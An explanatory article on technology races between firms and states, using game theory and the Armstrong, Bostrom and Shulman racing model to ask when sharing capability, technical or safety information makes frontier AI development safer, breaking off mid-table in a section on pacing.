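# Technology races and the sharing of information between rivals

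## What a technology race is and what rivals could tell each other

A technology race is a competition to be first to build a new technology. States have raced to build ironclad warships, hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. Firms race for patents. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete in much the same way.

Rivals in a technology race have good reasons to keep their work secret. But the technology may be dangerous, and a laboratory that hides its progress will often hide its accidents too, so each rival learns about the same hazards separately. How much harm the secrecy does depends on what the rivals are hiding and on what each would do if it knew more about the others.

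### Races, markets and arms races

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) calls a competition a race when the company that finishes first takes the largest reward, and compares such competitions with patent races. Being first matters less in ordinary markets. A bakery that opens second on a street can still make a living, because its income depends far more on its bread and prices than on its opening date. For AI companies, the paper lists several advantages of coming first: reputation, a hold on data, hardware and talent, and customers who would find it costly to switch. None of these shuts out the runner-up as completely as a patent does, so it is probably best to treat "race" as a matter of degree. A market is more like a race when the gap between first and second prize is larger.

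An arms race is different again. The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined it as a peacetime competition in which two states or coalitions keep increasing their armaments because their aims conflict or they fear each other. In what he called a quantitative race, each side builds up more of the forces it already has. France and Germany did this with soldiers after 1871. Germany added 25,000 men to its army in 1880, citing military reforms abroad, and another 20,000 in 1890, the year after France had reorganised its own army. In a qualitative race, each side tries to replace existing weapons with better ones. France, which had far fewer sailing ships than Britain, laid down four ironclads in 1858, and by May 1861 it had fifteen built or under construction against Britain's seven. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, nineteen to thirteen.

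Huntington distinguished quantitative arms races, in which the question is "How much?", from qualitative ones, in which it is "How soon?" He compared the first to a marathon and the second to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. A technology race is like one of these dashes, except that the competitors may be firms and the technology need not be a weapon.

Huntington thought that any single dash settled little, because a lead in quality never lasts. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and followed the American hydrogen bomb after only ten months. People who want their government to race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, expect a more lasting lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that their case rests on the winner gaining a decisive military advantage over every other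 state. If Huntington's pattern holds for AI, much of the reason to race disappears.

Some writers doubt that this race is under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rejects the idea that a race to superintelligence is inevitable, and finds that only Washington is promoting one. But a state can start racing without a real opponent. In 1909 the British government ordered four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected Germany of building warships beyond its announced programme.

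### Three kinds of information

That scare was a failure of information about the rival's strength. Huntington considered such information a precondition of any arms race, since a government can only match forces that it knows or believes to exist. But the information is often poor. In 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, and the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs, although the two countries agreed about the size of other countries' armies.

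Capability information is knowledge of how far a competitor has got and how fast it is moving. Rivals can also hold back technical knowledge, which is knowledge of how to build the technology, and safety information, which covers hazards, accidents, near misses, weaknesses and safeguards. Disclosing one of these can have quite different effects from disclosing another.

Suppose two laboratories, Kestrel and Marlow, are each trying to build a battery that holds twice as much energy per kilogram as any on sale. Carmakers will sign long contracts with whichever finishes first. Kestrel is close to finishing. Marlow is some way behind but believes the two are level, and it plans a year of safety tests before launch.

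- **Kestrel discloses capability information.** Marlow learns that it is losing. It may cut the year of tests to four months in order to catch up, or it may give up. Had Marlow been ahead without knowing it, the same sort of disclosure could have reassured it enough to keep the whole year.
- **Kestrel discloses technical knowledge.** Marlow drops its own chemistry, copies Kestrel's, and draws level. Kestrel has given away its lead and will want a good deal in return.
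- **Kestrel discloses safety information.** It reports that cells of this type caught fire when its engineers charged them below freezing. Marlow adds a cold-charging test, finds the same fault and spends three weeks fixing it. The order of the runners barely changes. Kestrel may even gain, since a fire in a Marlow car would frighten buyers away from both companies.

Capability information is the hardest of these to judge, because both sharing it and withholding it may make a race more dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were lagging were more likely to pick the unsafe option, which suggests that telling a laboratory it is behind can make it reckless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models pacing, the practice of holding back development so that safety work can keep up. In that model, a firm sees its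 rival's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes abandoning pacing more tempting. Secrecy about progress therefore makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

Sharing one of the three kinds of information can also reveal another. Kestrel's fire report reveals that Kestrel has working cells, and if it describes the fault in enough detail to be useful, it may reveal the chemistry too. A bare warning to test every cell below freezing reveals much less, but Marlow's engineers might reasonably doubt that the test is worth doing.

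### When knowing the rival's intentions matters

Kestrel might also want to know what Marlow is going to do. Whether knowing this would help depends on how each laboratory ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists represent such rankings as payoffs, numbers that are higher for outcomes a player prefers. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. John Nash defined the idea in 1950. Players won't necessarily reach an equilibrium, even if one exists. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no process of gradual adjustment that meets a few minimal conditions leads to an equilibrium in every game.

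In this example, each laboratory can either restrain itself and keep its full year of tests, or race. Each cell of the table below lists Kestrel's payoff first and Marlow's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Marlow restrains | Marlow races |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Kestrel races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Marlow holds back, Kestrel gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If Marlow races, Kestrel gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Kestrel does better by racing either way, and so does Marlow. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does.

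Suppose Kestrel learns for certain that Marlow intends to hold back. Kestrel still races, because its payoff is 5 if it races and 4 if it holds back. It also races if it learns that Marlow intends to race. News about Marlow's intentions therefore does not change Kestrel's choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes, each player here needs to know only its own payoffs.

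The stag hunt differs from this in one payoff. Winning alone is worth 3 to each laboratory instead of 5, perhaps because a battery rushed to market is likely to be recalled.

| Stag hunt | Marlow restrains | Marlow races |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Kestrel races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The name comes from a story that goes back to Rousseau, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. If Marlow holds back, Kestrel now does best to hold back too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If Marlow races, Kestrel still does best to race, because it gets 2 instead of 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both laboratories hold back and one in which both race, and both laboratories prefer the first.

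Here Kestrel's choice turns on what it believes about Marlow. Let *p* be the probability, in Kestrel's eyes, that Marlow will restrain itself. Then:

- restraint gives Kestrel 4*p* on average;
- racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*.

Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. If Kestrel knows nothing about Marlow and puts *p* at 50%, it will race (an expected payoff of 2.5, against 2 for restraint), even though it would prefer that neither of them raced. Evidence that raises *p* to 80% makes restraint the better choice (3.2, against 2.8 for racing). In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff is 4*p* for restraint and 2 + 3*p* for racing, so racing is better at every value of *p*, including 100%.

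More than one of the tables has been used to describe the race for advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, as a prisoner's dilemma, and then rejects that case. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race between states to superintelligence is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma". It argues that winning alone would be a poor prize, because a rival that feared for its survival might attack before the project was finished, the winner might lose control of the system, and the few people who did control it could overturn the winner's own democracy. Which game applies therefore depends on how a racer ranks victory against mutual restraint. Anybody who thinks victory would be worth more is in the prisoner's dilemma, however much they trust the other side.

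The rivals may also rank the outcomes differently. If Marlow prefers to win alone and Kestrel prefers that both hold back, Marlow races regardless, and Kestrel, knowing this, has to race too. In that case, better information about Marlow makes Kestrel less likely to hold back.

How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the required confidence falls as the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so verification (the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement) could be far from perfect and still work. The arithmetic partly supports this. Raising the payoff for joint restraint from 4 to 10 lowers the required confidence from 67% to 22%. But if that payoff stays at 4 and the payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −10, the required confidence rises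 to 92%. A state that expects to be at the winner's mercy is in something like that second position, and according to the paper, states fear this outcome. The paper's claim that imperfect checks could work is safest if a race that both sides ran would end almost as badly as holding back alone.

The paper also gives a case where fear of the rival leads a government to build. The government thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it does not. It regards these two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. If it had put the rival's chance at 5%, it would have held back for the same reason.

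A promise isn't enough to establish this kind of trust. Even in the stag hunt, a laboratory that plans to race is better off if the other holds back (3 instead of 2), so it has a strong incentive to promise restraint. Capability information would help expose a false promise. If Marlow has promised to slow down but its cells keep improving at the old rate, Kestrel has reason to doubt the promise. Such verification changes *p* without changing the payoffs.

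Unlike a promise, safety information can change the payoffs themselves. If Kestrel's fire report convinces both laboratories that a rushed launch would be ruinous for whoever attempts it, the payoff for winning alone may fall from 5 to 3, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But a finding that the danger is smaller than people feared would make winning alone more attractive.

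### Fragmented preparation

If neither laboratory says anything, both still have to prepare for fires. Fragmented preparation means that each competitor tests, learns and plans for danger alone, so they duplicate work and leave the same gaps. Marlow discovers the cold-charging fault nine months after Kestrel did, possibly through a fire of its own. Neither has tested how the cells behave after five years of use, because neither can spare the time, and neither knows that the other has skipped the test too.

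There is some reason to expect duplication. Huntington observed that separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time, even when they work in secret. He was writing about weapons, not their hazards, but laboratories that converge on similar designs will probably run into similar faults.

One sign of fragmented preparation would be a hazard that injured people at one company after a competitor had already found it, when a warning would have changed what the company did. Dated internal records could show this, as could a long delay between the first laboratory's fix and the last one's. Secrecy alone is weaker evidence, since two firms could guard every recipe and still exchange accident reports. Shared gaps in testing are harder to spot, because companies don't keep records of tests they never ran. These gaps tend to surface when someone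 compares several competitors' test plans, or pools their accident reports and finds a pattern that was too faint to see in any one company's files.

When two laboratories run the same test, the second run isn't necessarily wasted. Marlow's repetition of the cold-charging test might catch an error in Kestrel's if somebody compares the results, and that would be well worth three weeks of work.

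## How racing lowers safety, and what knowing the rival's position does

In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory either races or holds back. Real laboratories can cut corners by degrees, and a strong one can take more care than a weak one without losing its place. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model with both features in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). They had AI in mind, but the model fits any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage. They were surprised to find that knowing more about one another's capabilities may lead teams to take greater risks.

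### The model

A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the technology. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The payoffs are:

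- 1 to a team that wins without a disaster;
- 1 − *e* to a team whose rival wins without a disaster;
- 0 to every team after a disaster.

Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

The maximum capability μ measures how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point of score. If μ is 0.5, the best and worst teams differ in capability by at most half a point, so a weak team can beat a strong, careful one by being reckless. If μ is 5, recklessness rarely makes up for a lack of ability.

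The model assumes a safety–performance trade-off, in which effort spent on safety lowers a team's chance of finishing first. How much safety the teams give up to improve that chance depends on what they know.

### Three conditions of knowledge

In the first condition, no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Since all the teams are equally ignorant, they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

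Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

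*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

In the second condition, each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's. The same balancing of gain against loss now gives

*s* = *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)),

again with a ceiling of 1. Stronger teams are more careful, because they are likely to win anyway and have more to lose from a disaster. The strongest team always wins.

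In the third condition, everybody knows everything, and only the gap between the two best teams matters. Take Kestrel and Marlow, the two battery laboratories, and suppose that Kestrel's capability is 1.5, Marlow's is 1.3 and enmity is 0.5. If Kestrel chooses a safety of 0.4, Marlow has to go below 0.2 to beat it. A win at 0.2 would be worth 0.2 to Marlow. Letting Kestrel win is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2. Marlow therefore has no reason to overtake, and Kestrel cannot be any more careful without giving it one. Writing Δ for the gap, the leader's safety is

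*s* = Δ/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. Two evenly matched teams drive each other's safety almost to zero.

### Two worked cases

The overall risk is the average of 1 − *s* for the winning team, taken over all the capabilities that chance might hand out.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the teams are bitter rivals and capability matters a good deal. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1 and the risk is 0%. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/2. The better of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap between them, up to a maximum of 1. The gap also averages 2/3, but any part of it above 1 adds no safety, so average safety is 7/12 and the risk is 42%.

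Now let *e* and μ both be 0.5. The teams mind losing less than before, but cutting corners is much more effective. If nobody knows any team's capability, *s* is 0.5/(0.5 × 2), so the risk is 50%. With private knowledge, the better team's capability averages 1/3 and its safety is that divided by 1.5, so the risk is 78%. With public knowledge, the gap averages 1/6 and the leader's safety is twice that, so the risk is 67%. Moving from private to public knowledge therefore lowers the risk here, although it raised the risk in the first case.

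Applying the formulas to a few other values gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
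| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but it is hardly practical as a policy, because teams find out how good they are by doing the work. The realistic choice is between the last two columns.

### Why the order reverses

Public knowledge of capabilities helps most when the teams are not very hostile. A laggard that knows it is behind, and does not much mind losing, will let the leader win, so the leader can be careful. When each team knows only its own strength, a weak team would still gladly give way to a strong, careful rival, but it keeps racing because an even weaker and more reckless team might win if it drops back. In the fourth row of the table, where enmity is only 0.1, the risk is 70% when each team knows only its own strength and 19% when capabilities are public.

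Secrecy becomes the safer option as ability matters more, that is, as μ rises. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance of that falls as 1/μ<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of teams. When capabilities are public, there is danger whenever the second team is close behind the first, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, secrecy becomes safer once μ passes about 1.7.

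The paper calls its result an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread increases expected harm. Its conclusion that more information about capabilities raises the danger is too broad, because under its formulas, moving from private to public knowledge lowers the risk whenever μ < *e* < 1. In its section on information, the paper is more careful and suggests encouraging openness where capability and enmity are both low, and secrecy where either is high. It also warns that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that a stag hunt depends on.

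Lower enmity reduces the risk in every condition, unless the risk is already zero. In the first row of the table, halving enmity cuts the risk under public information from 42% to 23%. To lower enmity, the paper suggests building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

More teams generally raise the risk, except when capabilities are private and ability matters a lot. In that case, extra teams make a weak winner less likely, and the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five (last two rows). If the capabilities then leak, the risk with five teams is 22%.

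### When luck helps to decide the winner

In this model the highest score always wins. Real research involves a good deal of luck, and a team that is slightly ahead can still lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the model for a race between two states. A state that leads by *d* in performance wins with probability

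1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 2, 65% if *m* is 6, and 88% if *m* is 20. If *m* is zero, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the earlier model returns.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. When states know only their own capability, or not even that, the paper proves that risk rises with decisiveness whenever there is any risk at all. When capabilities are public, it proves only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided by a coin toss. In its simulations of the public case, risk climbs steeply as decisiveness (*m*) increases, then falls slightly once *m* passes 20.

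After disclosure, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close sharply cut their precautions to get ahead. Whether disclosure is good on the whole depends on which effect is stronger, which depends on *m*.

The case of two states that know they are exactly level shows why. If one cuts its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning rather than losing is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *m*ε*es*/4. The expected loss is ε/2, since the state already had an even chance of winning. The gain and loss balance when *s* = 2/(*me*). With enmity at 0.9, level rivals choose a safety of 0.11 if *m* is 20 and 0.37 if *m* is 6. If *m* is 2, they take every precaution. Luck therefore removes most of the danger from the races in which disclosure did the most harm.

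When capabilities are secret, the danger comes from weak states that race without knowing how strong their rival is. A fall in decisiveness changes their chances of winning only slightly at first, so they become careful more slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44 and found that secret capabilities were more dangerous than public ones when *m* was below 6, and less dangerous when it was above 6.

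Their paper therefore finds an information hazard only in highly decisive races, and even there it may be small. If *m* is unlimited, the 2013 formulas apply again, and for the values in that simulation they give a risk of about 49.5% with or without disclosure. The hazard is large only when small leads are decisive and ability also matters much more than corner-cutting, as in the bottom rows of the table.

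It is hard to tell how decisive a real race is, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confident the participants are about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what the work required. Spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4% of American national output by 1944. The first test went ahead in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which the project's calculations had found improbable.

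This fits the model, but the United States also went to war in December 1941, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness and their effects can't be separated in this example.

Racers' behaviour depends on how decisive they believe the race to be, so hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous even if the hype is wrong.

### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues also match the two effects of disclosure to historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this, and its air force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans rushed to build long-range missiles. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4, while they had 40, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case in which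 a state believed it was weak and took risks because the facts were private. The Soviet government might have prevented the build-up by credibly showing how many missiles it had.

The space race is their example of the opposite effect. The United States had given its satellite programme a low priority until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, for all to see. The Americans now knew they were behind but close. They hurried, failed in an attempt to launch a satellite in December, and put one into orbit in January 1958.

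South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race. Most weaker states accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because everyone could see how far behind they were.

The paper offers these cases as illustrations, and they are too few and too selective to test the model. The missile case also fits the model poorly. A build-up from 40 missiles to 1,000 is mostly a quantitative arms race in Huntington's sense, and its main danger was war, whereas the danger in the model comes from a faulty technology. In the model, a laggard gives up when it learns that it is hopelessly behind, but if the Soviet Union had published its true strength, the United States would have learned that it was ahead.

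It is also uncertain whether laggards give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, partly supports the idea that they do. In that model, a laggard that is either not very capable or only moderately hostile does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But the lagging participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* took more risks.

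### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Competitors usually test a technology many times before one of them finishes, and the eventual loser's tests can go wrong too. To account for this, Emery-Xu and colleagues define overall safety as a weighted average of the two sides' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. At γ = 1 only the winner's level matters, which is the case considered so far, and at γ = 0.5 both levels matter equally.

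Risk rises as the loser's share grows. When nobody knows any capability, each state's safety is its previous value multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*), unless safety is capped at its maximum. With enmity at 0.9 and equal shares, this factor is 0.55, so each state cuts its precautions by nearly half. This is a mild form of free-riding, because some of the benefit of a state's precautions now comes only if its rival wins, which a hostile state values little.

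The loser is also likely to be the weaker side, and weaker states tend to have been less careful in the first place. When the paper allows states to differ in how much they fear a disaster, even a government that fears it a great deal takes fewer precautions if its rival is cutting corners.

These results matter for disclosure because a competitor that knows it is losing may still be running dangerous tests. Persuading it to stop is more valuable when the tests themselves can do harm than when only the winner's product can.

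### What the models take for granted

The models' predictions rest on assumptions that may not hold, and some of these bear directly on what rivals should share.

**Capabilities are fixed.** Each rival's capability is set at random at the start and never changes. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that technology races are too short for states to expand their budgets much. But their own examples suggest otherwise. They include the Manhattan Project and the US space agency, which received more than 4% of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966. Rivals also learn from one another, with or without permission. Soviet spying probably brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two.

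If capabilities can change, sharing technical knowledge can lower safety by narrowing the gap between rivals. Suppose Kestrel leads Marlow by 0.8, capabilities are public and enmity is 1. Kestrel's safety is 0.8. If Kestrel shares enough of its chemistry to halve the gap, its safety falls to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technology to reduce enmity, and it may well do that. But by their formula, enmity would have to fall from 1 to 0.5 to bring Kestrel's safety back to 0.8. Sharing technical knowledge between close rivals is therefore risky unless they also merge or agree to stop racing.

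**Safety work always slows development.** Some writers on AI call this slowdown the "alignment tax", and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers in the United States and China are choosing to keep it as low as they can. It cites laboratories that have shut down their safety teams as evidence. The closures show something about the laboratories' priorities, but not how much the teams' work was slowing development or whether other staff took it over.

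Some precautions can save time overall, as a sprinkler does when it stops a fire from destroying a laboratory. Any team would take these for its own sake, so the trade-off between safety and performance begins only with precautions that bring no such net benefit. The amount of performance a team must give up for this further safety varies, and safety information can reduce it. If Kestrel discovers a fire test that takes half as long and publishes it, both laboratories can achieve the same safety while giving up half as much performance. In the model, halving this loss has exactly the same effect as doubling μ. With two teams and *e* = 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 67% to 33% if capabilities are private, and to 42% if they are public. Rivals can therefore gain from sharing safety methods that reduce this loss, even in races where sharing news of their progress would be dangerous.

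*Cooperating against Catastrophe* classifies the Armstrong model as a static game, in which each team chooses only once. But real competitors can watch each other and respond.

**In the 2013 model, only rivalry creates haste.** The model does not include the passage of time, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three sources of pressure to race: impatience for the returns, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. A developer with no competitors might still hurry for the first two reasons.

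### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to cause catastrophe.

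They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative, yet the firms race anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Reaching AGI is then worth 60 − 120 = −60 to the winner. A firm that stays out while a rival builds it gets −120, and a firm that enters with an even chance of winning gets −90 on average. Each firm is therefore better off racing if a rival would build AGI anyway, even though each would prefer that nobody built it.

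The authors told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, that this may explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It may also explain why a firm would ask for regulation of the whole industry, since a rule that slows everyone down can be worth more to the firm than being free to go fast.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on the same critical number. If there are fewer firms than that, the chance may fall, because some of the extra money can go to safety. It rises if there are more. This complicates proposals to restrict computing power across the board, because a restriction could leave a small group of firms with less to spend on safety.

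A firm that can credibly commit to going slowly does better in this model, because its rivals slow down too. Disclosure might help make such a commitment credible, as it would with Marlow's promise to slow down. A cautious government project could also lead rivals to slow down. Both results depend on rivals slowing down when a competitor does, but a rival that saw a chance to win outright would speed up.

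### Sharing the prize

Enmity in these models is partly financial. Developers would have less reason to cut corners if the loser received a share of the winner's profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this idea to the Armstrong model. A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes.

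Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let *w* measure how badly the firms regard the donation, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause has two effects. It shrinks everyone's payoff, multiplying it by 1 − τ*w*. It also shrinks enmity, multiplying it by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

Only the second effect changes how careful the firms are.

In the first worked case, with two firms, *e* = 1, μ = 2 and public capabilities, the risk was 42% and each firm's average payoff was 0.29. If both firms pledge half of any windfall and *w* is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56, the risk falls to 25%, and each firm's average payoff rises to 0.49. The firms are better off despite giving away half the prize, because they are more likely to have a prize to divide. If they pledge all of it, enmity and risk both fall to zero, and each firm's average payoff rises to 0.8.

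The gains depend heavily on *w*. If the firms regarded the donations as no better than a disaster (*w* = 1), enmity would stay at 1 however much they pledged, and the clause would only waste money. So the firms need some say over the causes, or at least need to approve of them.

Bova and colleagues also asked when firms would sign. In their version, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so no firm is bound by it alone. Firms gain the most from signing when the race is most dangerous. This remains true after capabilities become public. Firms can then often agree on a wider range of clauses than before, and they seldom want to withdraw from one they signed earlier. Capability information can severely reduce safety in a close and decisive race, but it does little to undermine this sort of agreement.

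Enforcement is the weak point because, as the paper acknowledges, a firm that wins may become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. The model also assumes that the firms can divide the prize and convert it freely into other things of value. That may be nearly true of profits, but it is much less true of military power. A government that fears for its survival is unlikely to accept a donation to charity as compensation for losing.

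## How races unfold over time, and how real competitors behave

When competitors can respond to one another, a laboratory that falls behind can drop out, and one that catches a rival breaking a promise can retaliate. By the early 1980s, economists were modelling patent races of this kind.

### Laggards who give up

Suppose Kestrel and Marlow each need a year of hard work to finish their battery, progress is perfectly predictable, and each can see how far the other has got. Kestrel then gains a one-week lead. Marlow can win only if Kestrel slows down, and Kestrel has no reason to do so while Marlow is still competing. Marlow would be spending money on a race it can't win, so it drops out. Kestrel can now finish at whatever pace is cheapest.

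Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole analysed this outcome in *Preemption, leapfrogging and competition in patent races* (1983). They found that competition lasts only if a laggard can leapfrog, meaning that it can overtake the leader before the leader reacts. It might do so through a lucky breakthrough, or by working at full speed for a while before the leader finds out. Harris and Vickers reached similar conclusions. In *Perfect equilibrium in a model of a race* (1985), a firm with a large enough lead can ignore its rival, which gives up. In *Racing with uncertainty* (1987), where progress depends partly on chance, the leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap closes.

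Openness about progress therefore tends to end these races unless the rivals are nearly level. In a patent race that is only partly good, because the remaining firm may take its time, but with a dangerous technology it would be welcome. However, the firms in these models can compete only by spending more money, not by risking everybody's safety, so the models don't show whether a firm that has fallen behind would take that risk rather than quit.

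### Racing and pacing under a shared hazard

Drew Fudenberg returned to the subject with Andrew Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which adds a danger that the two firms share. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is its starting level plus the sum of its speeds so far.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. The threshold is the level of capability the world can cope with, given the state of safety research and public institutions. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) stays the same or increases as the frontier rises further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.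 If the firms pause above the threshold, their existing technology remains unsafe until the threshold catches up.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, β. If both firms advance equally, both profits grow.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In pacing, firms that are level at the threshold both move at speed *g*, so the frontier never becomes dangerous. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may run some distance past the threshold, but then usually waits for its rival or for safety to catch up.

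To see when pacing pays, start both firms level at the threshold and let *r* be the rate at which they discount future profits. If they pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year, so each pound of current profit is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If they race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they also face a hazard λ that could end everything. Each pound is then worth

1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

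Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by slowing down. If *g* is 0.5, α − β is 0.1 and time is measured in years, it is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05 a year. Profits then grow at 10% a year under racing and 5% under pacing, so the firms gain by pacing only if racing carries a hazard of at least 5% a year. In the full model the hazard may rise as the race goes on, so the paper uses an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard.

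Each firm also has to consider a rival that races regardless, so this condition alone does not determine what the firms will do. Suppose Kestrel is slightly ahead, at the threshold, and Marlow is certain to race. Kestrel can gain a short period of safety by slowing to speed *g* until Marlow catches up. It then loses growth of (1 − *g*)α, which is more than before because Marlow is not slowing down in return. Kestrel will slow down alone only if the hazard exceeds this loss. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the loss is 15% a year.

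These two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions. The table uses the same numbers and a discount rate of 15%.

| Hazard a year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can last as an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing only |
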